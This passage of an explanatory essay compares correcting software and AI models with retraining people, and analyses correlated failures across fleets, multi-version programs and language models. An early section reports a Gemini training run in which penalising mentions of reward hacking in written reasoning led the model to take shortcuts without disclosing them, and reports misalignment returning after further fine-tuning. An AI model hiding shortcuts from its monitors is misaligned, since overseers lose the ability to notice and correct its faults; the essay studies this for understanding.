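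According to Dubiński and colleagues, the corrections still often lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even in the contexts that triggered it. But a clean result on a standard test does not show that the fault has gone. If none of 800 answers to ordinary questions is bad, the true rate for such questions is probably below about 0.4%. That limit does not apply to other kinds of question, which some users may ask all day. A developer who knows which data caused the fault can write test prompts that resemble them, but it is hard to guess which prompts to try when the cause is unknown.

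### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

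During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms, which Google used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

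If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have risen from 11 to about 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. The words therefore disappeared much faster than the openly discussed shortcuts, and someone who judged the correction by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

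The incentives explain why. Let a be the reward for an honest attempt at a task and b the higher reward for a successful shortcut. A penalty p applies when the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | a |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | b − p |
| Takes a shortcut silently | b |

If a model is penalised only for shortcuts it discloses, any penalty means that an undisclosed shortcut earns a higher reward than a disclosed one. Even with an enormous penalty, the undisclosed shortcut still earns more than an honest attempt. Training on these rewards therefore favours leaving shortcuts undisclosed, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to deceive. To make honest attempts earn the highest reward, the developer has to detect shortcuts in the solutions themselves or change the task so that shortcuts no longer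 work.

The penalty also makes later corrections harder, because developers lose a way of noticing faults. In its safety report, quoted by thezvi, Google says that "we avoid training directly against our monitors" so that the model's reasoning stays informative. It still uses what the monitors find to remove weaknesses from the training tasks.

### Whether a corrected fault returns

Developers keep fine-tuning their models after a correction, and customers may fine-tune them again. Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether corrections survive this further training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Forty good examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer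 than the bad ones, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the corrected model became misaligned again.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more general "rebound". Fine-tuned models quickly returned to their earlier behaviour when the training reversed direction, however long the first stage had lasted. This happened whether the first stage of training was good or bad.

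*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), by contrast, put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful and corrective training and found that the training gradually lost its effect. With one widely used set of corrective data, the first correction lowered the model's score for unsafe behaviour from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds the score settled at about 0.77, and neither kind of training changed it much. Corrective data made by swapping the good and bad answers in the harmful examples worked better, but its effect also weakened from round to round. The model became slightly less useful as training went on.

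If rebound is common, whether a correction lasts depends on where the fault came from. Betley and colleagues' model was well-behaved until it was trained on 6,000 further examples, so the correction returned it to behaviour it had learned in its much longer earlier training. When a fault comes from the original training, the correction works against that training, and later fine-tuning for another purpose may weaken it. Developers can catch this by keeping the test for each old fault and running it on every new version. A customer who fine-tunes a corrected model would have to run the tests too, but may not know that the fault existed.

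## How well retraining people works by comparison

Software corrections can fail, break something else or wear off. The alternative is to leave the work to people and retrain them when they make mistakes. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Sendhil Mullainathan, a professor at the University of Chicago, argued that retraining people is harder than correcting software. He compared two of his own studies of racial bias, one of people and one of a computer program.

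In the first study, from 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more calls for interviews. The second study, from 2019, examined a program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The program, which has affected about 100 million people, estimated how sick patients were from how much their care had cost. Because American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program rated black patients as healthier than they were. Without this bias, more than twice as many black patients would have received extra help.

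The bias in hiring took far more work to find than the bias in the health program. The researchers collected advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for employers to call. For the health program, they needed only patient data and statistics. The hiring bias was also harder to remove. The résumé study found bias on average but did not show which firms were responsible, and Mullainathan wrote that training against unconscious prejudice has "a modest impact at best". He and his colleagues had already built a corrected prototype of the health program, and so had its manufacturer. Many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

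The two cases differ in other ways besides whether a person or a program was biased. The hiring managers worked for many separate employers, whereas the researchers corrected a single kind of software. The software's fault also had an unusually clear cause, since it predicted cost when it should have predicted sickness. The essay describes a prototype and willing customers, but it does not say how many more patients got extra care.

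A correction can be harder when nobody agrees on the right answer, as with hiring software. Fortune (2019) describes a study, led by Cornell computer scientist Manish Raghavan, of 19 companies that sell such software. The companies say that their customers' workforces become more diverse. Raghavan replied that "simply recommending more people is not a guarantee you are recommending the right people". Other critics, according to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. They could accept that software is easier to change than people and still object to using it for those decisions.

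Mullainathan made his argument conditional on regulation. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein had argued in an earlier paper that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, given the right safeguards. In the 2019 essay, Mullainathan calls for rules that make developers store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and for a well-funded agency with trained auditors, neither of which the United States had. Without access to that data, an outsider investigating a biased program might have to send in applications from invented people, much as Mullainathan and Bertrand did.

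### Getting people to take the training

The essay says little about how well retraining works, but randomised trials have measured it for several kinds of work. One of the largest tested training against phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In each of eight months in 2023, the hospital sent every employee a fake phishing email. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw an ordinary error message. The training pages either gave general advice or explained the warning signs in that email, and they were either plain text or asked questions.

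Training reduced the share of employees who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees fell for a message about a password, while 31.0% of the control group and an average of 30.8% across the four trained groups fell for one about the vacation policy. The hospital also requires a longer security course every year, but employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees elsewhere, in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones.

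Lack of attention probably explains much of the weak effect. Depending on the version, employees closed the training page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, and completed only 24% of sessions overall. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one but didn't finish. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but employees who finished a plain text page showed no such reduction. Each additional text page an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This may be partly because frequent clickers had more chances to complete several pages, but the researchers did not see the same pattern with interactive training.

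The hospital also had no good way to tell who needed training. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and avoiding one email did not strongly predict avoiding the next. The average employee clicked on about 12% of the emails. If everyone had been equally likely to click, 64% would have done so at least once (1 − 0.88⁸). The actual figure is not far below that, so the mistakes came from much of the workforce rather than a small gullible group. An employer therefore can't look up which employees need training the way a carmaker can look up which cars have a faulty software version.

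A mistake in the experiment allowed a rough comparison with a software defence. The hospital had to set its email system to let the fake messages through. In two of the months the setting was wrong for one group, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the fake messages sent to them. The filter protected even people who would never have read a training page, but this was not a fair test, because real attackers design their emails to get past it.

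### Training that changed behaviour

Training can work much better when people spend more time on it and practise. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, tested a 16-hour course with the Chicago police. They thought that officers under stress settle too quickly on one explanation of what they see, such as that a glint in somebody's hand is a gun. The course taught officers to notice this and look for other explanations. It had four sessions, usually several weeks apart, with about four trainers for every 16 officers. Officers discussed videos, practised on a simulator with life-sized figures, and afterwards explained what they had seen and why they had acted as they did.

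The researchers chose 1,059 of 2,070 officers at random for the course. Over the following four months, officers in the control group used non-lethal force 38 times per 1,000 officers per month. Those assigned to the course used it about 9 fewer times per 1,000 officers per month, a reduction of 23%. The course also led to 23% fewer arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer, for which officers can often choose not to make an arrest.

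The trial found no sign that officers used less force because they were avoiding work or taking more risks. Overall activity did not fall, and the officers assigned to the course took about half as many days off for injuries on duty as the control group. In simulator tests, they were more likely than the control group to fire at people who posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to fire at others. The trial may have underestimated the effect on force, because officers from both groups worked in the same units and could have influenced each other.

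The course took much longer to reach officers than a software update takes to reach machines. Classes began in March 2020, stopped after two weeks because of the pandemic, resumed in September and ended in February 2021. Attendance was compulsory, but district commanders could keep officers back for other work, and 86% of those assigned took the two introductory sessions and at least one of the practical ones. The course cost $807 to $864 per officer, and the savings from fewer injuries exceeded that. The trial included nearly a fifth of the department's active officers. At the same price per officer, training all active officers once would have cost about $9 million.

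Dube and colleagues knew of no earlier large randomised trial in which police training had significantly reduced the use of force. They note that police departments often adopt courses without much evidence that the training works, and that the common training against unconscious prejudice appears ineffective. The average course may therefore achieve much less than the one they tested.

### How quickly people forget

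The effect of the Chicago course seemed to weaken within a year. Over the full twelve months, the course reduced force by 12% and the selected arrests by 18%. If the control group's rates stayed steady, those averages imply reductions of about 6% and 15% in the last eight months. The estimates are too imprecise to show when the effect faded, but the researchers expected officers to need refresher courses.

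Studies of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) measure forgetting more directly. Most people trained in this emergency treatment for a stopped heart rarely use it, and an instructor can score their technique on a mannequin. *CPR Training for Nurses* reports that 112 nurses scored an average of 19% on practical skills before a course, 93% just after it and 83% ten weeks later. After two years, the average was 37% among the 42 nurses who took the test. The other 70 missed it because they had moved to other hospitals.

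The nurses had therefore kept about 86% of their improvement after ten weeks and 24% after two years. Both figures roughly fit a constant rate of forgetting, with half of the improvement lost every 48 weeks or so. If h is this half-life and people retrain at intervals of T, the average share of the improvement that they have between courses is

(1 − 2^(−T/h)) × h / (T × ln 2)

With h at 48 weeks, this gives:

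| Time between courses | Average share of the improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Two years | 52% |
| One year | 70% |
| Six months | 83% |
| Three months | 91% |
| One month | 97% |

Traditional CPR courses are repeated every one to two years, according to *Part 12* (2025) of the American Heart Association's CPR teaching guidelines. On these figures, the nurses would be working with only 50% to 70% of what the course taught them.

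How quickly people lose a skill varies a great deal between groups and skills. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* summarises a study of 205 medical students that found average retention of 74% after 18 months and 61% after 42 months. Health workers in *eHBB*, a trial of refresher training for newborn resuscitation, forgot faster. Three months after the course, the share who passed a test of ventilating a newborn with a mask had fallen by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of refresher they had received. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) covered many kinds of skill and found large losses after more than a year without practice, with smaller losses on physical tasks than on mental ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that most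 studies in such earlier reviews covered short periods, and it assembled 457 reports to measure the decline over time more precisely.

Retraining restores skills that people have lost. In *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training*, 99% of birth attendants passed a practical test after their first course, 81% passed just before a refresher about six months later, and 99% passed after it. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026), a review of 20 studies, found that short, frequent sessions generally work better than one long course, though several of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. The best interval is less clear. In one trial that the American Heart Association describes, nurses who practised every month did best after a year, but more people missed sessions when they were held more often. *Analysis of acquisition and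 retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between retraining every three months and every six.

Employers also lose the benefit of training when staff leave. A hospital that loses 70 of 112 trained nurses in two years has to train their replacements, even if the nurses who left still remember the course. A new robot can come with every earlier correction installed, and its software does not deteriorate from disuse. However, a later update can undo a correction, and further training can bring back an AI model's old behaviour.

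### The 17 years from research to practice

Three papers put the delay in medical research at 17 years, but they measured different things. People often cite the figure as the average time research takes to reach patients, which would be far longer than even the slowest recall. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, by Morris, Wooding and Grant, traced the claim in 2011 and found the three among 23 papers that measured some delay in medical research. One of the three looked at how old the research behind the care of newborn babies was, and another at the development of drugs. Only the third measured the time until doctors used the finding, and it reached its total by adding together delays from separate studies.

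Later figures are similar but have their own bias. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports an average of 14 years for health research in Hong Kong, ranging from 11 years for Chinese medicine to 19 for dentistry. These figures come from case studies that universities submitted as examples of their influence, so they exclude findings that nobody used.

These figures include time spent on research, clinical trials, publication and approval, so none of them measures how long doctors take to change their habits. The eight weeks Waymo spent on its school bus fault, by contrast, are counted from when a car first passed a bus. A closer human equivalent would be the time from when a health authority tells doctors to change a treatment to when most of them have done so. Morris and colleagues identified the time between publication and practice as one of the main gaps in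 the evidence. They also thought some delay was necessary to make sure that a new treatment is safe and works.

### People and machines on the same measures

The table sets the trials of retraining beside the software corrections in earlier sections.

| Measure | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first effect | Chicago: sessions spread over weeks or months, with less force in the four months after them | ChatGPT: new system prompt two days after the faulty release was complete. Waymo: first repaired cars 44 days after the first known school bus event |
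| Share reached | 24% of phishing sessions completed; 86% of assigned Chicago officers took most of the course | All of Waymo's cars; about 99% of cars in three over-the-air recalls |
| Fidelity to what was taught | 99% of birth attendants passed a test just after training, but each person may understand the lesson differently | Units with the same version have the same instructions or weights, including any mistakes |
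| Decay | About a quarter of the nurses' improvement left after two years | None from disuse, but later updates or training can undo the correction |
| Side effects | Fewer injured officers in Chicago; more clicks among employees who completed several text pages | At least 15% to 24% of fixes to four operating systems were wrong |

Software's advantage in reach and decay is so large that differences between the cases probably do not explain it. The comparison of speed is weaker, because the pandemic interrupted the Chicago course and a manager can tell staff about a simple change within a day. The figures for side effects measure different things, since the operating-system study counted fixes that harmed users, while the trials mostly measured whether training had its intended effect. Harm from training may therefore be more common than the table shows.

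Neither Mullainathan's pair of studies nor any of these trials corrected the same fault in people and in machines. A hospital could make that comparison for phishing by randomly assigning some departments to training and others to a stricter email filter, then counting how many harmful links people clicked and how many genuine messages were lost. For driving, researchers could compare how often people and Waymo's cars pass the stopped school buses they meet, before and after a warning to drivers and an update to the cars.

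### What people can do without retraining

People can often change what they do after a single instruction, without a course, as when a manager tells the night shift that a door is broken. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller phishing study in which a short email warning of the consequences of another mistake worked as well as training. Drivers also follow unexpected instructions from strangers, such as a police officer at an intersection. They can remember the instructions when a van blocks their view of the officer, which Waymo's cars could not do reliably before their update in autumn 2026. People's advantage over chatbots has become smaller, since a chatbot can also follow a new written instruction immediately, although it may lose track of the instruction in a long conversation.

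People can also adapt a general lesson to situations its teacher never mentioned. The Chicago course taught officers to ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?", rather than telling them what to do in each situation. It had no unit on racial bias, yet total arrests of black people fell by 11%, while arrests of other people did not change significantly. Dube and colleagues suggest that officers who think more carefully may rely less on stereotypes. Training an AI model on a narrow subject can also affect its behaviour elsewhere, but developers have found it hard to predict whether the effect will be good or bad.

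Another advantage is that people can refuse a bad order. The Waymo car that got a wrong answer from a remote assistant in January 2026 drove on past the school bus. A human driver could have seen the flashing lights and waited, although five human drivers passed the same bus without anyone telling them to. The ability to refuse also makes people harder to correct. The hospital employees who closed the training page were refusing a reasonable request, and an employer cannot easily prevent such refusals while keeping employees willing to refuse bad orders.

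Finally, people given the same lesson do not all misunderstand it in the same way. In the Chicago course, officers privately wrote down what they thought was happening in a video, then compared answers. The exercise worked because officers with the same training often saw the same scene differently, so one could notice what another had missed. Most of the hospital's employees did not click on even the most convincing email, and any of them could have warned the rest. Identical programs that receive the same misleading message are more likely to make the same mistake, and if they all make it, no unaffected copy is left to raise the alarm.

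### Mistakes that people share

People's mistakes are not independent either. The employers in the résumé study made their decisions separately and without common software, yet on average they favoured the same applicants. They lived in the same society and had presumably absorbed some of the same prejudices, which nobody could have removed by correcting a single source.

A shared workplace can have a similar effect. The hospital's employees were about 17 times as likely to fall for the vacation email as for the least successful password email, whether or not they had received training. An attacker who finds a subject that everyone at an organisation cares about can therefore expect many people to make the same mistake at about the same time. People vary more than copies of a program do, but an employer still can't assume that one person's error will be isolated.

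Professional habits can also lead people to build the same fault into different machines. Mullainathan recalls a childhood family photograph in which only the teeth and the whites of the eyes were visible, because the equipment had been set up for white skin. His father saw the same error in the health program, whose designers had also failed to consider everyone who would depend on it. Mullainathan's point was that a camera is easier to fix than a prejudiced photographer. But the example also shows that designers can overlook the same people for decades, and that replacing one designer with another may not help.

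Manuals and courses are a more direct cause of shared errors. Millions of people take CPR training every year, and many of their courses follow the same guidelines. If those guidelines recommended a harmful technique, instructors would teach it to everyone. Because people take courses one to two years apart, the mistake would spread slowly enough for somebody to notice it before everyone had learned it. But correcting it would also take a year or two, because each person would have to come back to learn the right technique.

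## Why shared software makes failures correlated

A faulty release spreads through a fleet much faster than a harmful CPR guideline would spread through training courses. The average number of failures need not be higher than among people, but the failures are more likely to happen together, and 3,000 failures in one hour can do far more damage than 3,000 spread over months.

### The same average with a wider spread

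Suppose each of N units has probability p of failing in a given hour. Let Xᵢ be 1 if unit i fails in that hour and 0 if it does not, so that the number of failures, S, is the sum of all the Xᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts influence each other. The expected number of failures is therefore always

E(S) = Np

The variance, which measures how widely S spreads around that average, does depend on whether units fail together. Each unit contributes p(1 − p) to it. Each pair of units adds twice their covariance, or 2ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the two fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is

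Var(S) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Take a fleet of 3,000 cars with p = 0.001. The expected number of failures is 3 an hour whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is very different:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures in an hour | Chance of more than 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 71% | 0.4% |
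| 1 | 95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column uses 70 because Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Because the formula gives only the standard deviation, the two percentages for ρ = 0.01 also assume that the failure rate varies from hour to hour according to a beta distribution, a common model for such data.

With a correlation of even 0.01, when one car fails, the chance that any particular other car fails in the same hour is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. On average, 33 of the other 2,999 cars fail too. Enlarging the fleet doesn't average this risk away. As the fleet grows, the standard deviation of the number of failures shrinks as a share of the fleet if failures are independent, but at ρ = 0.01 it never falls below 0.32% of the fleet, more than three times the average share of cars that fail.

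Correlated failures also make a fleet look safer than it is, because most hours pass without any failures. At ρ = 1, the fleet has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure, whereas a fleet with independent failures would have about 3,000 in that time. If all units behave identically, watching 3,000 of them for an hour gives no more information about p than watching one for an hour.

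### When rescue, repair or patience runs out

The spread in the number of failures matters, as well as the average, because only so many failures can be dealt with at once. A workshop that can repair ten robots a day can fix three in a morning but needs ten months to fix 3,000. If each failure did the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm would depend only on the average number of failures.

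Waymo ran into a limit of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm this first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for answers in streets already jammed. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

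Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He thought the company could not help so many robotaxis at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The failures also made each other worse. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

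Seventy assistants can handle more than 70 requests in an hour if each request takes a minute or two, so whether they can keep up depends on how often cars need help and how long each request takes. Outsiders cannot work this out. Seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

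Public tolerance also has limits, though they are harder to measure. California's freeway ban on Waymo followed eleven incidents within six weeks, and regulators might have reacted less strongly to the same number spread over several years.

### A fault in every unit and a failure at the same moment

Many units fail together only if they share a trigger as well as a fault. Waymo's recalled cars all had the school bus fault, but they did not all fail at once because they met stopped buses at different times and places.

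The effect of a trigger on ρ is easy to calculate. Suppose a trigger is present in a share t of all hours. A unit fails with probability a in those hours and b in the rest, and apart from the trigger the units are independent. Then

p = ta + (1 − t)b

ρ = t(1 − t)(a − b)² / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose a blackout affects one hour in 10,000, or about one every 14 months, and stops 30% of the cars. If p is still 0.001 overall, the blackout causes only 3% of all failures, but it produces a correlation of about 0.009, nearly the value in the middle row of the table. An engineer who measured ρ over a year without a blackout would find no correlation and would be unprepared when a blackout stopped 900 cars.

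The correlation ρ alone doesn't determine how likely it is that many units will fail together. In this example, the chance of more than 70 failures in an hour is about 0.01%, compared with 0.4% under the beta distribution with almost the same correlation. Operators therefore need to know which triggers their units share and how many units each trigger could stop.

A date or place can trigger the same failure in many machines at once. When eight American F-22 fighter jets first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the aircraft were nearly lost (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). If the jets had flown on different days, the first jet's failure would have warned the pilots of the others. Weather can also be a trigger, and floods stranded several Waymo cars in San Francisco on one day in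 November 2026.

An update can both introduce a fault and trigger it. If new software crashes when it starts, each unit fails as soon as it installs the update, without any other trigger. An attacker can choose the trigger and wait to use it until it would do the most damage.

### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that paper to compare autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, while a semi-autonomous one needs a person to authorise each attack. He used the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone could correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long a person takes to intervene.

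Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that could use the same software to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the software misidentified friendly radars as enemy ones, either weapon could hit at most one wrong target. If a reusable drone needed human permission to attack, its controllers could stop it after the first mistake. But a fully autonomous one could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

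He then considered the whole force. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type, so a military has to add up the damage potential of all those operating at once. One soldier's mistake can also kill many people, but he thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In terms of the formula, his worry is that p could fall while ρ rises, so that failures become rarer but occasionally involve a whole army.

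In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), Branko Ruzic similarly warns that an AI error today would be repeated at every point in a network that ran the same model. He contrasts this with March 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew, which he attributes to that single battery's identification system. The contrast is probably too sharp. Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18 ten days later, so the weakness may not have been confined to one battery.

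Scharre may also have overestimated how differently people behave. About 31% of the hospital employees in the phishing trial clicked on the same fake message about vacations. Still, people seem to vary more than machines. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Even a correlation of 0.2 would make the variance of 3,000 people's combined error about 600 times what it would be if they erred independently. Forecasting is also very different from choosing targets. But these three models came from different companies, and copies of one model should normally be more alike.

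### Whether correcting the fault once is an answer

One reply to Scharre is that engineers can correct a shared fault in every machine at once, so it need not recur. Suppose 3,000 machines share a fault, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of failing because of it. If they fail independently, there are about 3 failures a day. If engineers remove the fault after 50 days, it will have caused about 150 failures in total. A group of 3,000 people who made mistakes at the same rate would also make about 150 in 50 days, but if nobody managed to retrain them, they would make about 1,100 within a year.

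Now suppose that a shared trigger appears on one day in 1,000 and makes every machine fail. The average is still 3 failures a day, but the trigger's first appearance causes 3,000 at once, as many mistakes as the people would make in 1,000 days. This may happen before anyone knows that the fault exists, in which case a correction can prevent only later failures.

The reply therefore works well for a fault like the one with school buses, where the first few failures serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. It also requires the correction to work, and Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again a few months after their repair. Scharre himself noted that a military could correct a fully autonomous weapon before its next mission, but he was concerned about the damage it could do during the first one, such as killing friendly troops or escalating a crisis.

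After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update that informs the cars of regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should make the next blackout less disruptive. During the traffic jams of 20 December, before the update, Waymo could still limit the disruption by instructing its cars to pull over and park. A commander may be unable to send such an instruction to weapons whose communications an enemy is jamming, and jamming is one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous.

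### Programs written by different people

If identical software makes failures coincide, different software might keep them apart. Engineers have tried this since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a machine runs all the versions at once, and the majority decides the output. If three versions each fail on a share q of inputs, independently of each other, at least two fail together on a share

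3q² − 2q³

For q = 0.001 this is about three in a million, more than 300 times better than a single version.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independence would imply, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

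About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed, but whenever the second program failed, so did the first. Differences in the programmers' backgrounds didn't do much to prevent shared faults. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of the shared faults.

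Critics objected that the programmers were students, not professionals. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the launch problem may be close to a worst case, because many internal errors have no visible effect until particular inputs expose them in several programs at once. In later experiments, groups of three versions failed less often than single versions, but the improvement varied widely. In a NASA study, an average group failed only 4 times less often. In a study by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the factor was about 13, or 58 with a voting system that could also correct errors.

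Bishop also describes the theory behind these results. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to fail on the hard ones. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. One program then fails on an average share E(θ) of inputs, and two independently written ones fail together on

E(θ²) = [E(θ)]² + Var(θ)

The second term is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. A hard input can therefore make different programs fail together, as a blackout can with different cars. Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard, and in principle their programs could fail together even less often than they would by chance. Bishop reports such a case, in which one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two faults could not both cause a failure on the same input. But variety among programmers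 does not protect against an error in the specification they all follow.

Engineers also cannot easily prove that two versions fail independently enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish this at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million hours. A single test machine would take over 11,000 years to run for that long.

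### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million further cases, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

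Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. A group could not outvote the circle error when two of its members shared it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model had written them all. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions to the model hardly helped. Even the best pair of models got only 97% of results fully correct, compared with 98% for the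 stronger model alone. Most of the twelve were small or older models, so the percentages may not hold for the best current ones.

### Errors that language models share

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models with more answer options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did pairs of more accurate models.

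Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people would tend to choose them too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models to estimate how plausible each wrong answer was. After correcting for this, they still found some excess agreement among 38 models. They then measured how much the models differed by compressing pairs of texts from different models, as one would a computer file. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs of models that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' texts did not predict fewer shared errors.

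Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that act as judges by choosing the better of two answers. They used the factor from the variance formula to calculate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten judges based on small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones made the errors more independent but could make the verdicts worse. A mixed group of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority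 vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

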